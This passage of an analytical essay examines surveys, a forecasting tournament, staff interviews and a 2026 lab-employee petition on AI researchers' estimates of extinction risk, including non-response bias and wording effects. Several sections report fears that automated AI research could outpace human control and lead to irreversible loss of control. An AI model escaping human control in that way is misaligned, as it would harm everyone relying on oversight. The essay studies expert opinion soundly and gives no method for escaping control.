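The AI experts gave a figure about eight times as high as the superforecasters' figure. Technical knowledge of AI is unlikely to be the whole reason, because experts on nuclear and biological threats also gave a higher figure, about five times the superforecasters', and the data aren't enough to distinguish it from the AI experts' figure. All three expert groups have spent their careers on subjects where things might go terribly wrong. That could have made them better at recognising such dangers or too ready to see them, and people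 with a gloomy outlook may have been more likely to choose those careers.

Four months of discussion barely changed anything. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other. They consider this puzzling if participants were Bayesians, people who update their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a superforecaster would have needed to reach the AI experts' figure:

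odds after = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real

A probability of 0.38% means odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% means about 1 to 32. Moving from the first to the second takes evidence that is eight times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. A clever argument rarely meets that standard, since people would probably have invented it in either case. So part of the deadlock may be reasonable. But the same reasoning applies to the experts, who must have based their higher figure on something and didn't lower it when they met skilled forecasters who disagreed.

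Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they wouldn't be embarrassed in 2022 if their forecasts about 2100 were wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence, since anyone who fears systems that don't exist yet should forecast the same pattern. The same people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, which is stronger evidence because one would expect it from people who mostly talk to others who share their concern.

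The tournament makes it less likely that arguments alone explain why safety researchers are so worried, but it doesn't rule out socialisation in general. Four months of debating opponents is very different from years among friends and colleagues, and superforecasters with established habits may be harder to influence than a 20-year-old in a student group. The organisers ran a smaller follow-up in 2023 to find out what the two sides were really disagreeing about.

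Events have not yet shown which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. That should make the superforecasters less confident in any low risk estimate that relied on slow progress, but it doesn't vindicate the experts, who made the same mistake. The most worried participants had made fairly ordinary forecasts about the near future, so their accuracy by 2025 reveals little about whether they are right about 2100.

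## Do company researchers differ from academics, and does each lab have its own view?

In the largest surveys, estimates of extinction risk differ little by employer, even though people in this debate bring up employers more often than any other trait. In ESPAI 2023, respondents from industry and academia gave the same median, 5%. Equal medians could still hide a moderate gap, since both could be 5% even if 35% of one group and 48% of the other gave 10% or more. A very large gap is unlikely, though.

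In the 2024 University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their main worries also differed a little. Among company researchers, 7% worried most about hype, 9% about jobs and 0% about the environment, while among university researchers the figures were 4%, 7% and 2%.

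The gap on jobs is weak evidence. Only 23% of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, so at most about 850 of the 3,718 people who answered the question came from firms. With groups of that size, chance would produce a two-point gap about one time in twenty. O'Donovan and colleagues also sorted the answers into 51 categories, so a few gaps could arise by chance. By their figures, the gaps on hype and the environment are too large to have arisen this way.

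Company researchers think the public worries too much, and they also worry more about hype themselves. Someone who thinks AI is less powerful than its reputation could easily give both answers. One of the sample answers under "hype" complains that people either oversell AI or treat it as evil, as if they lived in a science fiction film.

On other questions, similar shares of industry and academic researchers agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Although companies have a stake in the rules on training data, 43% of industry researchers thought AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on a text or image, close to the 47% among academics.

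### The labs inside "industry"

None of this reveals much about frontier labs. A survey's industry group can include people who build fraud detectors for banks or vision systems for cars, and only a small part of it may work on the most capable general models. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 company researchers, of whom 100 work at frontier labs. If 80% of the lab researchers and 45% of the others put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, the share for industry as a whole is:

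(0.80 × 100 + 0.45 × 900) ÷ 1,000 = 48.5%

If the share among academics is 45%, industry and academia differ by 3.5 points, while lab researchers differ from academics by 35 points. The industry median would still be below 10%. Differences between labs could also cancel out, with one lab well above the academics and another well below.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that researchers closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it. Their sector comparison can't test this for frontier AI because it doesn't show the people who train the most capable models as a separate group. Sector is also a poor measure of closeness, since a professor who studies language models may be much closer to the technology than a company engineer who uses AI to forecast electricity demand.

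### Twenty-five interviews

Severin Field, who ran the survey of 111 experts in 2024, later co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews covered AI systems that help develop frontier models, and whether these could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people.

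Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse by speeding everything up. In 17 interviews, people feared that development would outpace human attempts to understand or control it. The concern extended beyond the labs. Only five interviewees did not rate the risk this highly, so at least four of the nine academics did.

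The groups differed more about the path to automation. Lab researchers mostly expected steady improvement of current tools to be enough. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

Employer was far from a perfect predictor of people's views, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Only 14 of the 25 people interviewed had never worked at a lab, so at least two of the doubters must have worked at one.

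All the lab researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A former lab researcher thought experience mattered most, because people inside the labs remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, as well as mistaken arguments that progress would stall. Lab researchers also mentioned a selection effect, with "deep believers" often leaving academia to join the labs.

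Academics described different pressures. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Field and colleagues attribute this to peer review, which rewards criticism, and to the field's broken promises, which Conitzer also cites. Another academic said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical participants explained the labs' confidence by saying that companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems will do.

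Some of these reasons are better evidence about AI than others. Someone who has watched many sceptical predictions fail has good reason to doubt the next one, provided they also remember the optimistic predictions that failed. Fear of looking like a crackpot is not evidence about AI, and it may change what academics say more than what they think. The investor argument explains why a company would promise rapid progress, but it is a weaker explanation of why its staff would call that progress dangerous.

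The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from MATS, which funded the study. People who agree to talk for an hour about automated AI research probably find it more important than their colleagues do. The interviewers also asked how worried people were only after a long discussion of how automation might happen. Field identified the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted people into categories for the charts, so nobody knows how far a second human reader would have agreed.

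### Who signed in July 2026?

A much larger group of lab staff signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described the list as striking because it brings together staff of companies that normally compete fiercely, in an industry under enormous commercial pressure to keep building larger models.

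In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, the day of publication, and counted the names from each of the largest employers. The list had 1,134 names at that point. The AI researcher Andrew Trask made a slightly later count that evening and divided it by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

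| Employer | Signers in akrolsmir's copy | Signers in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no count | no count | unknown |
| Others | 18 | no count | no count | unknown |

LinkedIn gives only a rough count of employees, because some people have no profile and others don't update theirs when they leave. But the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for these errors to explain. Anthropic would need more than 16,000 employees, about three times the LinkedIn figure, for its share to be as low as OpenAI's.

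The Google figure is much less reliable because it compares signers from anywhere in Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud, with the headcount of Google DeepMind alone. The true share for Google DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. Meta has the same problem, since its signers include a content producer and an engineer at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. Mowshowitz described xAI, the remaining company that Field and colleagues count as a frontier lab, as "conspicuously missing".

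### Why is a signature not a survey answer?

A survey records agreement and disagreement, while a petition records only the people who agreed and also signed. The share of staff who sign is the product of two numbers:

share who sign = share who agree × share of those people who sign

Suppose 60% of staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the statement. The observed shares of staff who signed would follow if 16% of those who agree signed at Anthropic and 5.5% at OpenAI. The same shares would follow if 82% of Anthropic's staff and 28% of OpenAI's agree, and 12% of those who agree signed at each company. The signatures alone therefore can't show whether staff at the two companies differ in their views.

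Several things could make people at one company more likely to sign. The list passed 1,000 names on its first day, so the organisers must have collected many beforehand, and the result depends on whom they contacted. Mowshowitz thinks they concentrated on senior people. Anthropic endorsed the statement, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at both companies could sign without defying their employer, and some may have signed partly to please it.

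The wording also allowed people with very different views to sign. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, praises it for asking only for preparation, for using the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and for leaving the full extent of the danger unstated. Nate Soares of MIRI criticizes this vagueness. He suspects readers will take "emerging risks" to mean problems like AI models breaking into other companies' systems, while many signers have in mind machines that replace humanity.

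The Decoder also pointed out that the signers disagree with each other, as their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. A third OpenAI signer opposed stopping and looked forward to living alongside many artificial superintelligences. The three signed the same text and share an employer, but their estimates of P(doom) could differ greatly.

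The ranking of companies can change with the subject. In the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Google staff outnumbered OpenAI staff by more than five to one, whereas OpenAI had far more signers than Google in July. Google's staff may care more about military uses of AI than about its pace, or the organisers of the military letter may simply have had better contacts at Google.

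The July list kept growing after these counts, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324. That 17% increase is too small to change the order of the companies unless nearly all the new names came from one of them.

### Warnings from staff and disagreements between leaders

In September 2026 a few lab employees went much further than the July statement. Jacob Coxon issued a warning as he left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, supported it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano also backed Coxon and saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

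Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July statement, which does not mention extinction. So had Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. His public comment on signing was mild and did not indicate how high his estimate was. He wrote that a change of pace may be needed and would take preparation, so it is obviously good to have the option. For some signers, then, the statement is a minimum they could agree on with colleagues, and it understates their concern.

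The same may not be true of all 1,134, since only a few people warned of extinction in public and several of them work on safety. The warnings also don't show which lab has the most worried staff, because equally worried staff will issue more public warnings at a lab that tolerates them.

Company leaders also differ in public, most clearly over the July statement. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a rebuttal the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was more dangerous. Yet Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the statement and commented that society might not be ready for the rate at which AI is progressing. Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

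Leaders who agree about pacing can disagree about other dangers. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed another July letter, on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In the company's own position, published three days later, Dario Amodei stressed that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the US, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

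Positions like these come from a company or its chief executive, and they are a poor guide to what the staff think. Even Meta's leaders do not share a single view, since its chief executive and chief scientist publicly took opposite sides within a day of each other.

### An older comparison by organisation

The closest thing to a survey that separates organisations is small and dates from May 2021. A researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. Of the 44 who replied, 27 gave an affiliation. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. This outcome covers more than extinction, so the answers should be higher than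 estimates of extinction alone.

The mean answer was about 40%. Respondents from MIRI averaged 80% and respondents from OpenAI about 21%, and nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The MIRI and OpenAI respondents were specialists working on the same problem, yet the gap between them is far larger than any the big surveys have found between industry and academia.

But only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and the person asking the questions was a colleague known for high estimates. Leaving those five out would lower the mean from about 40% to about 35%. In another survey from around the same time, 75 respondents gave a mean estimate of 23% and a median of 10% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. That survey counted deliberate misuse as well as accidents, which should have raised the estimates. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation in it was from MIRI.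 The questions were also worded differently, so the number of MIRI respondents isn't the whole explanation, but a few people from one organisation can clearly distort a small survey.

The MIRI researcher also misjudged how worried other specialists were. The survey's other question was about the chance of drastic losses caused by too little technical safety research. The researcher had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put that chance above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 such respondents (58%) did. Since someone in the middle of this community can be that far off, even insiders' impressions of what "everyone at OpenAI" or "everyone at Anthropic" believes deserve some suspicion.

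### What could make labs differ?

Something all frontier labs share, such as access to unreleased models, might explain why their staff's views differ from those of academics. It can't explain any differences between the labs unless some have much more of it than others.

Private information probably accounts for part of the gap in views between lab and university researchers. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote on signing that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now "kind of" wishes they were harder. Outsiders can't see for themselves how easy those improvements are to find. Matthew Rahtz of Google said the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. The information gap may also widen. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use,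 and only a fifth expected a public release.

Private information explains the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI much less convincingly, because both companies train frontier models and see unpublished results. OpenAI's staff were presumably best placed to learn what had gone wrong in the Hugging Face hack, a week before the statement appeared, yet Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate. This is only modest evidence, because other influences on signing could have hidden an effect of the incident.

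**Hiring** can differ between labs. Anthropic tells prospective investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". A company that describes itself this way would probably attract more applicants who worry about AI than one that mainly sells advertising. Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, had earlier written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and others, as Chivers notes.

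Hiring also determines how many people at a lab do each kind of work. At least a dozen of Meta's 62 signers gave job titles in safety, security, alignment or preparedness for dangerous AI. These jobs probably make up a much smaller share of Meta as a whole. If people in these jobs are especially likely to sign at every lab, a lab with a large safety department will look more worried than one with a small department, even if people in the same job think alike at both. A fair comparison would match people in the same job at different labs, such as safety researchers or engineers.

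The interviews contain some evidence that workplaces shape researchers' views. Participants generally told Field and colleagues that people in their organisation shared their views, and lab researchers described leaders who encourage them to think about the dangers. But researchers might say the same things at a lab that hired only people who were already worried. Encouragement can also make a subject easier to discuss without changing anyone's mind. One lab researcher said that even colleagues who do not believe in AGI discuss these questions at work, whereas academics fear they could lose funding for raising them. The four former lab researchers had mixed views on how clear the path to automated AI research was, but they are too few to show whether leaving a lab changes minds.

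Lab employees have a financial interest. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards. That is about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A few very large awards could account for much of that average, so a typical employee may receive a lot less. By November 2026, Anthropic had applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq, and a listing usually makes employees' shares much easier to sell.

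Anthropic's staff signed the public warning more than anyone else, even though a share offering was only a few months away. They should have been reluctant to sign if money mainly led people to play down the danger. Critics can reply that the statement served the company. Huxiu reported that some academics and practitioners thought leading companies were losing ground and using the petition to try to change the rules through regulation. Signing also carried little commercial risk, because the statement asks for a system that would cover competitors too and does not commit any company to slow down alone.

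Companies seem to adjust their language to the audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its investor documents and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Three months earlier, Amodei had signed a statement about AI development accelerating beyond human control. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he may find any investor document too mild. Even so, the contrast fits Coxon's claim that senior people soften their language in public, and it is a reason not to infer private beliefs from anything a company publishes.

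OpenAI and Anthropic both give their staff a large stake in rapid growth, so financial interest alone does not obviously predict that staff at one would sign three times as often as staff at the other. If a company's earliest employees were more or less worried than its recent recruits, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was money or the kind of person who joined early, because the earliest employees often have the most valuable shares and may also have been the most committed to the company's mission.

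**Limits on speech** could produce a difference in signatures even where opinions are the same. Of the 1,134 people on the July list, 267 (24%) did not give their names. They may have feared their managers, or wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse. If managers are the main reason, anonymous signers should be more common at Meta, whose chief executive attacked the idea, than at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed. Anyone could check this, because the list shows each anonymous signer's employer. A higher anonymous share at Meta would suggest that its 62 signatures understate agreement there by more than Anthropic's 533 do. It would not show by how much, since the most nervous employees would not have signed even anonymously.

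## Who is missing from the surveys, and how much does wording matter?

Surveys are better evidence of opinion than petitions, but they miss everyone who ignores the invitation. About 85% of the researchers whom the ESPAI team contacted in 2023 did not answer. If their views on AI risk differ from those of the researchers who answered, the published averages are wrong, and comparisons between groups may be too.

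The gaps begin with the sampling frame, the list of people a survey team could invite. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published at one of six venues in 2022. A researcher at a frontier lab who published at none of them that year could not take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list also left out the leading AI ethics conferences.

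The team found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them answered. That is a response rate (the share of people contacted who take part) of 15%. A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer are a random slice of those invited. Non-response bias is the error that arises when they are not, and its size depends on two things:

error = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

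With 85% of the experts not responding, a ten-point difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents would put the result off by 8.5 points.

Grace and colleagues tried to keep that difference small. They offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, people offered the money were substantially more likely to respond. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a 15% response rate is ordinary, though an ordinary rate can still leave a large bias. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested about 10% for invitation lists of this size.

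### Who answered ESPAI?

The best available check for who is missing is to compare people who responded with people who did not. In 2023 Grace and colleagues did this for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their jobs, publications and education. The table shows how likely each group was to respond relative to the base rate for everyone invited. The 2016 column shows that survey's published shares converted to the same measure.

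| Group | 2016 | 2023 | Response rate this implies for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | not compared | 61% | 9% |
| Women | about 60% | 66% | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | not compared in this form | 69% | 10% |
| People from Asia | about 91% | 84% | 13% |

The 2023 figures come from the preprint, in which Grace and colleagues give all four relative to the base rate. The journal version instead describes the figures for industry researchers and women as how common each group was among respondents compared with non-respondents. Read that way, the industry figure means that industry researchers responded at about 65% of the base rate, so the choice of definition hardly matters. Chance matters more, at least for women, because only about one person in ten in these samples was a woman. On a rough calculation, the true figure for women could easily be 50% or 90%.

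Grace and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2016 check, which compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for non-respondents, and had about 2,700 citations each, against 4,500. The team called these differences small. They are too large to be due to chance, but they probably had little effect on the results, because seniority and citations had little connection with forecasts. The shortfall of people from Asia among respondents could easily have been due to chance.

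Mitchell ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually respond when strangers ask her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this reach mostly junior people and people keen to be heard. The checks support her suspicion about junior people, but they can't show whether respondents were unusually keen to be heard, because university web pages don't include that information.

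### What can reweighting fix?

The standard correction is to give more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Suppose that 30% of invited researchers work in industry (an invented figure). If they respond at 61% of the overall rate, they will make up only 18.3% of respondents. A sample of 1,000 would then include 183 people from industry and 817 from elsewhere. To restore the 30:70 split, the analyst counts each industry answer 1.64 times (300 ÷ 183) and each other answer 0.86 times (700 ÷ 817).

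The effect on the result depends on how much the groups disagree. The percentages below are also invented, and show the share of people who give extinction at least a 10% chance.

| | Industry | Others | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups nearly agree | 42% | 40% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| The groups differ | 70% | 40% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

The change in the overall figure equals the group's missing share of the sample multiplied by the gap in opinion. In the second row, that is 11.7 percentage points × 0.30, or about 3.5 points. So even a serious shortage of industry researchers and a very large disagreement together change the overall figure only modestly.

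A worse problem is that reweighting treats the people who answered as typical of their group. Suppose the 70% in the second row applies only to industry researchers who responded, and the figure among those who didn't is 30%. Since only about 9% of industry researchers responded, the true figure for industry is about 34%, and the true figure for everyone is 38% (assuming the other group's answers are representative). Reweighting made the estimate worse, raising it from 45.5% to 49%, because it gave extra weight to people who were unlike their colleagues.

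Reweighting ESPAI's real results by the traits in the table would change them little. Industry and academic researchers had the same median for extinction, 5%, so changing their shares would leave the combined median at 5%. Region matters slightly more. About 39% of the people who forecast HLMI and whose region is known had a first degree from Asia. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, their proper share is about 46%. They expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so correcting their share would bring the combined forecast forward by a little under a year. AI Impacts points out that people educated in Asia also gave a higher median for extinction, so the correction would make the survey show slightly more concern.

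Weighting cannot correct for differences within a group between people who answered and people who did not. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If we assume nothing about the people who did not answer, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about why people did not answer.

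To get such evidence, AI Impacts suggests offering a random group of researchers far more than $50, which should bring in people who would otherwise have refused. If that group's average answer then differs from that of the other respondents, the original sample was biased, and the size of the difference gives a rough idea of how much. If the average stays the same as the response rate rises, there is less reason to worry.

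### Who is missing from the other surveys?

The University College London survey invited a much broader group, people who had written AI preprints, which should include more people who work outside universities. But O'Donovan and colleagues didn't pay respondents, offered the survey only in English and found people to invite through papers written in English, so a researcher who reads and publishes mainly in Chinese would have been very hard to reach. ESPAI's venues also publish in English. Among the UCL respondents who named a country of work, 25% worked in the US, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The survey had respondents in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of the respondents in those countries were in China or India, and the other 45 countries had fewer than 300 respondents between them.

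AI Impacts complains that O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL dropped 20% of completed surveys and do not appear to have measured non-response bias. The complaint about dropped surveys is weak, since the team kept only people who had ticked a consent box. The complaint about non-response bias is more serious, because without a comparison like ESPAI's, nobody can tell which groups are underrepresented, even on traits that are easy to look up.

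*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports on a panel of 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers over several rounds. About 8% of the panel reportedly came from Asia and 4% from frontier companies, which would be roughly 22 and 11 people. These groups are too small to compare experts by region or employer. Reweighting would not help much, because each of the 11 people from frontier companies would have to represent a large part of the field.

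The Delphi process also makes final answers less useful for studying how experts' backgrounds relate to their views. Members who read each other's reasons may move closer together, which is part of the purpose, but this can shrink any initial gap between groups. First-round answers would be better for detecting such a gap.

### Did the sponsor shape ESPAI's results?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of work on AI risk, paid for ESPAI 2023. Critics told Scientific American that AI Impacts' links to effective altruism may have influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected particularly to being told to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim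 van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that it has little reason to please funders because funding for this work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 the team tried different combinations of logos and affiliations on the invitations, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

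These replies make deliberate distortion unlikely, but Dietterich's complaint doesn't depend on it. People who think extinction is important will tend to write more questions about it, whoever pays them. Likewise, O'Donovan and colleagues study how society should govern technology, and they wrote a questionnaire about public concerns and responsibility.

His objection to assuming HLMI is logically sound, but the assumption doesn't seem to have raised the answers. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave answers of 10% or above to the direct questions about extinction, which don't assume HLMI, compared with 38% for the conditional question. However, the direct questions also defined disaster more broadly, which may have raised their figures.

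His refusal may matter more than his argument, because it is a clear example of someone staying out of the sample over his opinions. AI Impacts gives two replies to the concern that such people bias the results. First, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Second, respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of extinction of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so activists can't be producing that figure.

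The second reply deals well with an excess of worried people but less well with a shortage of sceptics, since someone who refuses because they think the subject is nonsense won't be among the respondents who have thought little about it. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why they did so. Only twelve explained, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, one being that "long-term" risks take attention away from "systemic problems". AI Impacts thinks even 10% would be a high estimate of the share of non-respondents who refused for such reasons.

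In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A rough calculation shows how much missing sceptics could change that result. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, the true share would be 53% and the median would still be at least 5%. If one in six non-respondents were sceptics, as in that tiny poll, the share would fall to just under half and the median would drop below 5%. The headline figure therefore holds if a moderate share of non-respondents were sceptics but not if a large share were, though even then a great many researchers would take the danger seriously.

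### Is wording more powerful than background?

Two people with identical views can appear to hold very different ones if they answer different questions. The ESPAI team assigned its question wordings at random, so any difference in answers between wordings, beyond chance, must come from the wording.

In 2023 about half of those asked about HLMI estimated how many years it would take for its probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. People asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, though a perfectly consistent person would give the same forecast in either format. That 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues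 combine them to get the published figure of 24 years.

Region mattered more than wording in 2016. In that year's regression, asking for years shortened the expected wait by about 29%, while the regional gap was nearly threefold. By 2023, the effect of wording had grown to a factor of two and the regional gap had shrunk to a factor of roughly 1.6.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks has a far bigger effect. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI, which is defined by tasks. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two events should come at about the same time. The team does not know why the answers differ, but the job question followed questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and perhaps concrete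 examples remind people of obstacles.

Wording also affects answers about extinction. One group gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and another gave the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Yet the second group's median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%, a difference too large to be likely by chance. Describing a cause may make the outcome easier to picture. The doubling of the median is as large as the difference between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America or Europe.

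The largest wording effect comes from outside ESPAI. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI, and gave some of them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, along with an answer box in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, a median of 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts doubts that they would. Someone who meant one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, which would not easily explain the many answers of 10% and above. The effect has also been found only once. The next ESPAI could easily test it on researchers by giving a random part of the sample the lightning example.

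These differences in wording don't explain the regional gap, since people from every region saw both formats. Wording is a much bigger problem when comparing groups across surveys. If one team asked Chinese researchers to name years and another asked Americans to give probabilities, the format alone could produce a 17-year gap between people who agreed completely. The Delphi panel's results also depend on wording. Its members gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to such thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%.

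### How can 3% and 38% both be right?

Only 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry, which O'Donovan and colleagues regard as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. In ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. People on each side of the argument cite the figure that supports their view.

When people can name only their biggest worry, nearly every answer gets a small percentage. Even the UCL team's largest category, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, could express concern about as many dangers as they liked. The table compares the two surveys on similar subjects.

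| Subject | ESPAI 2023 | Named as main worry, UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% said it deserves substantial or extreme concern | 8.8% |
| Dangerous groups using AI, or malicious use | 73% said it deserves substantial or extreme concern | 10.6% |
| Economic inequality | 71% said it deserves substantial or extreme concern | 3.8% |
| Extinction or a similar outcome | 38% gave it at least a 10% chance | 3% |

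The figures from the UCL question are lower than those from ESPAI's questions by a factor of about ten for false information, thirteen for extinction and nineteen for inequality. The low UCL figure for inequality doesn't show that researchers are relaxed about it, and the 3% for extinction is no better evidence that they dismiss that risk.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about misinformation, especially if she expects any extinction to happen after she retires and is certain that fake videos are distorting elections now. She would also name extinction in response to an open question only if she thought of it herself, whereas ESPAI asked about it directly.

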